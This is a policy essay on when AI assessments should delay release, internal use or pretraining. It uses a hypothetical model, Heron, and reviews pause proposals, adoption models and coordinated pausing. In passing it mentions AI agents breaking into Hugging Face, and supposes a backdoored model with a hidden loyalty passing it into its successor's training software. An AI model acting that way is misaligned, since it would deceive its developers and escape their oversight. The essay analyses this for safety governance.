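An AI model can do harm before its release, whereas a drug still in the laboratory endangers few people. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Other harms mostly arise after release. A model that gives out people's addresses on request does little damage until strangers can use it.

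### One model that fails one assessment at a time

Suppose a company has just finished a model called Heron. It wants to use Heron internally, release it to the public, and start pretraining Heron 2 next month. Heron passes every assessment except one:

| The one failure | What should wait | What could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heron gives out home addresses from its training data | Release | Internal use, and pretraining of Heron 2 once the addresses are out of the data |
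| Someone altered Heron's training data, and nobody can explain why | Internal use and release | Pretraining of Heron 2 on checked data, without Heron's help |
| Hostile web pages easily misdirect Heron | Release, and internal tasks that involve outside material | Other internal use, and pretraining of Heron 2 |
| Nobody has looked for unplanned social consequences | Wide release | A small pilot, internal use, and pretraining of Heron 2 |
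| A thief could easily copy the company's weights | Pretraining of Heron 2 | Security work and small experiments |

If the company offers Heron as an online service, the delay over addresses may last only days, while the company adds a filter and repeats the test. If it wants to publish the weights, users could switch the filter off, so the company would have to make the model itself stop giving out the addresses.

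Tampering matters even before customers use a model. If Heron has a hidden loyalty and writes part of Heron 2's training software, it could pass that loyalty on to Heron 2. Stopping internal use would be expensive for a company that relies on AI for most of its code, but the company could return to its previous model while it investigates, provided that its records of that model are reliable.

Weak protection of the weights is the clearest reason to delay pretraining, and it was one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so. But weight security is not one of the proposal's three properties, so a rule that covered only privacy, tampering and adversarial data could have missed the problem.

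A failure by Heron on any of the three listed properties would seldom justify stopping Heron 2, unless Heron 2 would inherit the problem through the same data, the same software or Heron's own work. One could object that a failure is also evidence about the company, since a firm that can't explain who changed its training data may have other problems it doesn't know about. This seems a good reason to let an outside auditor check the plans for Heron 2 before pretraining starts, which demands much less than stopping all development until Heron is fixed.

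### Whether an assessment can reveal or reduce the risk

Since tests can miss data leaks, hidden loyalties and jailbreaks, a rule that required certainty would be a ban, even if the regulator called it an assessment. *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023) recommends that companies not release generative AI systems until they are "proven safe and effective" for their intended use. Taken literally, this standard would keep every current chatbot off the market.

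The words come from drug regulation, where people don't read them literally. Regulators approve cancer drugs with severe side effects because the disease is worse. An AI regulator could likewise set a threshold relative to the alternative. For example, Heron might have to give out private addresses no more often than the model it replaces.

Relative thresholds have two weaknesses. The old model may have been bad, and a new model that only matches it would be bad too. And if three times as many people use Heron, the same leak rate produces about three times as many leaks. A regulator could deal with the second problem by limiting the expected number of leaks per year instead of the rate.

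A threshold can also depend on how much harm a disclosure could do. A regulator that would accept 1,000 disclosures of old office telephone numbers a year might accept only one of the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. Testers may be unable to show that a model meets such a low limit, in which case the developer would have to show that it had removed this kind of record from the training data. Choosing the limits is a value judgement, and it would be better for a regulator to make it openly than for a product manager to make it just before a launch.

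Very strict standards also have a drawback that their supporters sometimes ignore. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who generally favours restraint, warns against requiring a formal proof or an overwhelming consensus before development may resume. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself. He argues that other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, continue during a pause, so whether to extend it should depend on what the extra time would achieve.

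An assessment may also look for the wrong thing. According to The Regulatory Review, the authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far more dangerous problem of exploding boilers. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, similarly criticizes precaution for giving little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. The three listed properties are specific enough to avoid this criticism, but it does apply to the demand to look for unplanned consequences. This is another reason to require only a search of fixed length.

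### Whether assessors need more time than they have

Some tests, such as the one for leaked addresses, are quick if the company has prepared for them. A developer required to run these tests could start preparing earlier, and development as a whole might hardly slow.

Other assessments take longer than the interval between model releases. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. A reviewer who needed 11 weeks for each model would still have been working on the first when the last came out, though one investigation might cover several of them, since the four presumably have much in common.

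Institutions need even more time than testers do. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Engineers may be able to repair a filter comfortably within six weeks, but that is very little time for a government to create an agency and hire people who understand the filter.

The time needed therefore depends on how good the assessment has to be. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks mature risk management for AI could take decades. Nuclear engineers can concentrate on a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core, whereas AI could be involved in anything from biological weapons to invasions of privacy. Future models also have no accident record from which to estimate probabilities. He therefore rejects both delaying AI until risk management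 is mature and leaving it unrestricted until then.

Karnofsky argues that companies should develop safety practices the way they develop products, by publishing an early version of those practices, noticing what goes wrong and improving them. His main examples are if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain protections if its models reach a certain capability. He accepts that the first versions will be vague and poorly justified, and suggests that critics pay more attention to how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the questions they listed as open.

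This is a good answer to anyone who wants perfect methods before testing starts. A regulator could require a rough leak test this year and a better one next year. But companies can also weaken their rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its earlier commitment to pause. Early rules would be more trustworthy if a company could tighten them whenever it liked but needed an outsider's agreement to loosen them.

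### What developers would do with the time

A pause is useful only if people learn or repair something during it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, makes this condition central to the case for pausing. The 2023 open letter did not specify which experiments would be run during its proposed six-month pause.

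Some people suspect that AI companies want a slowdown for reasons other than safety. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the calls for one are about safety or are a strategic retreat. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that each new model costs more than the last, and that the journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slower race would help the laboratories by showing investors a clearer path to profit.

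A company may delay development both to protect people's data and to save money. If it fixes a leak of people's addresses, those people are protected whatever its motives. Motives matter more when nobody can check what the company did. The company can address this by stating beforehand what the delay should produce, such as a new filter and a repeated test, and letting an outsider confirm it.

Another concern is how the developer uses its computers during a delay. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, advises companies to plan for pauses by finding other projects for the idle machines. If those projects are experiments on how to train better models, a delay meant for safety could speed up the next training run. An outside evaluator should therefore see how the company uses its computing power during the delay and how many people it has moved to safety work.

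But a rule that stopped all work on advanced AI would be a mistake too. Carlsmith thinks AI models will have to do much of the research on alignment, because human researchers are too few and too slow. That research needs computing power and access to capable models, so the rule could prevent the work it was meant to make time for. This matters less for privacy, where people already know how to search a dataset or repeat an extraction test.

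### The harm avoided and the benefits postponed

Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, points to advances in cancer detection, tools for disabled people and tutoring, and warns that a pause would delay such benefits. He would rather make it easier to stop using AI if it goes wrong, and run small-scale experiments, which can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them. He does not rule out a pause, but wants the fears behind it to rest on more than speculation.

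*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes its formal argument with a two-period model. Each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability *μ*, AI is harmful and each unit also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The government can learn whether AI is harmful only from real use. If it is harmful and a share *x* of society adopts it in the first period, the government finds out with probability *x*.

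Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first (*δ* = 0.9). If the government could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below one in three. If it can learn and then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile as long as

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period, and the last term is the expected benefit of continuing if no harm appears. The inequality holds up to a 49% chance of harm. Society can therefore accept an expected loss in the first period, because it will stop if the result is bad.

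The answer changes if nobody can reverse adoption. With a 30% chance of harm, the best first-period adoption is 100% if the government can withdraw the technology, but only about 59% if it cannot. (These figures come directly from the payoffs in the model, since the thresholds printed in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra errors.) Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers discover the harm over time without anyone adopting the technology:

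| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Learning favours faster adoption | Slower for optimists, usually faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | Learning makes no difference | Slower for optimists, no difference for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

Testers can find many address leaks, signs of tampering and jailbreaks in a laboratory, so Gans's case for learning from real use is a weak argument against waiting for those tests. It is much stronger for unplanned social consequences. Nobody can find out in a laboratory how a homework assistant affects a school system over three years, so holding it back until someone knows could mean never releasing it. A pilot would be better, and both sides should be able to accept one that delays wide release by a few months. Collingridge's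 dilemma is a reason to keep the pilot easy to reverse.

Delaying the most advanced AI could postpone very large benefits. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives. With each year of delay, some of them would die before it arrives. On these assumptions, Bostrom finds that delays of more than a few years are generally not worthwhile, even if the initial risk of disaster is very high, though the result depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk.

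Carlsmith agrees with much of the reasoning but thinks several years of delay could easily be worthwhile. He uses the world average annual risk of death, about 0.75%, whereas Bostrom uses 2.5%. If safe superintelligence would end all these deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of an AI disaster by at least about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If one counts only risks to humanity as a whole, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1% a year without AI, a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough. The choice between these standards depends largely on how much future generations matter, which is a value judgement.

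A two-week delay to Heron's release involves much smaller stakes. It would probably not postpone superintelligence by two weeks, because the company's research would continue. The main effects would be that the company loses revenue and customers wait longer for a better assistant. Heron's users benefit from an earlier release, but the person whose address it gives away may never have used it. For that reason, many people would think it fair to make users wait two weeks to protect her, even if their total benefit is large.

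### Whether others would create the same risk

If one company waits and its competitors don't, the harm may happen anyway. How much of it would happen depends on the property.

When a company stops using a model with a hidden loyalty, the loyalty does not move to another company, so waiting prevents most of the harm whatever competitors do. The benefit is less clear for leaked addresses, because customers may switch to another chatbot that learned from the same web pages. If a regulator applies the same test to every chatbot sold in its country, customers can't escape the rule by switching. Misuse is the hardest case, because a criminal who can't use Heron will look for whichever model is easiest to break, including open models that anyone can download. Delaying Heron would still give defenders some time, but perhaps only a few months.

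#### The incentives to race

Carlsmith argues that AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a stag hunt, cooperation is each side's best choice as long as it expects the other to cooperate. In his example, humanity has a 50% risk of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

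To see the incentives, suppose that you value a future led by your country at 100, a shared future at 75, a future led by the rival at 50, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your expected results are then:

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

Your best choice is to do what the rival does, whether that is going slowly or rushing, so convincing the rival that you will go slowly is worth a lot. But this reasoning depends on you believing in the danger. If you thought the risk from being the only one to rush was below 32.5%, you would expect to gain by rushing even against a slow rival. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country or company that does not believe in the danger may rush regardless.

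This kind of belief is part of the present disagreement. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports President Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. Chinese critics have called the American proposals a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Amodei thinks that US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every US company waited six weeks and Chinese developers continued at full speed, the delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The US would probably still be ahead after one such delay. If it waited six weeks with every model over two years, it would fall behind unless research continued during the delays or Chinese developers slowed down too.

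#### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett designed their 2023 proposal for this problem. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers receive a warning and stop training and deploying similar models, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. Meanwhile, the first developer contains the model, investigates it and adds protections. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

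Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or each sign a contract with the same auditor. A government could also legally require them to pause. They find the single auditor particularly promising because it is more reliable than goodwill and easier to arrange than legislation. Schuett said in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that he was not particularly excited about purely voluntary schemes and that governments should probably enforce the requirements at some point.

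A contract among competitors to stop work may break competition law, which normally forbids companies from jointly restricting supply. Separate contracts with an auditor might avoid this. The problem is unresolved, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. Another weakness is that a company behind its rivals might welcome a pause, or even try to trigger one, to catch up.

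Coordinated pausing would be excessive for most of Heron's failures. If Heron gives out addresses, its competitors should run the same test, but they have no reason to stop training. But if the company bought a tampered dataset from a contractor who also supplies four competitors, all five should stop using it until someone has checked it, though they could continue all their other work.

### From one delay to a general slowdown

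A delay that applies to every model can slow the pace of development. Suppose a company would otherwise finish a new model every 16 weeks, and each assessment adds two weeks during which the company makes no other progress. It would then produce models about 11% more slowly, or about 41% more slowly if each assessment added 11 weeks. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working while they wait. If the assessors could also do most of their work during training, the effect might almost disappear.

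Some economists defend a limit on pace instead. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a company that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. In their model, people learn about the technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and nobody can reverse an expansion. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows or wants gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the company may expand the technology in each period, and adjusting the limit as new information arrives. A company with private reasons for caution can still go more slowly.

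This supports a flexible speed limit over a fixed six-month pause. It also supports rules that apply again at each stage, which Carlsmith prefers to a single pause followed by a renewed race. However, the proof concerns one company, so it doesn't address competitors abroad. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and calculate the best path from public information, which no AI regulator can do yet.

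A general slowdown makes the most sense for risks that nobody can assess well within a few weeks or months. Auditors can't rule out a hidden loyalty in Heron today, and an extra month would probably not change that. They need better methods, which may take years to develop. If hidden loyalties become harder to detect in Heron's successors in the meantime, delaying each model by a month would not solve the problem, but slowing the development of all of them might.

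A slowdown would help only if auditing methods then improved faster, relative to the models, than they do now. Slower progress in AI would let auditors catch up if they mainly need time to think and experiment, but it would hold them back too if they mainly need more capable AI models to do the auditing. Researchers could test this by giving auditors the same set of secretly altered models every year, once with last year's tools and once with the newest AI. If most of the improvement came from the newest AI, the case for a general slowdown would be considerably weaker.
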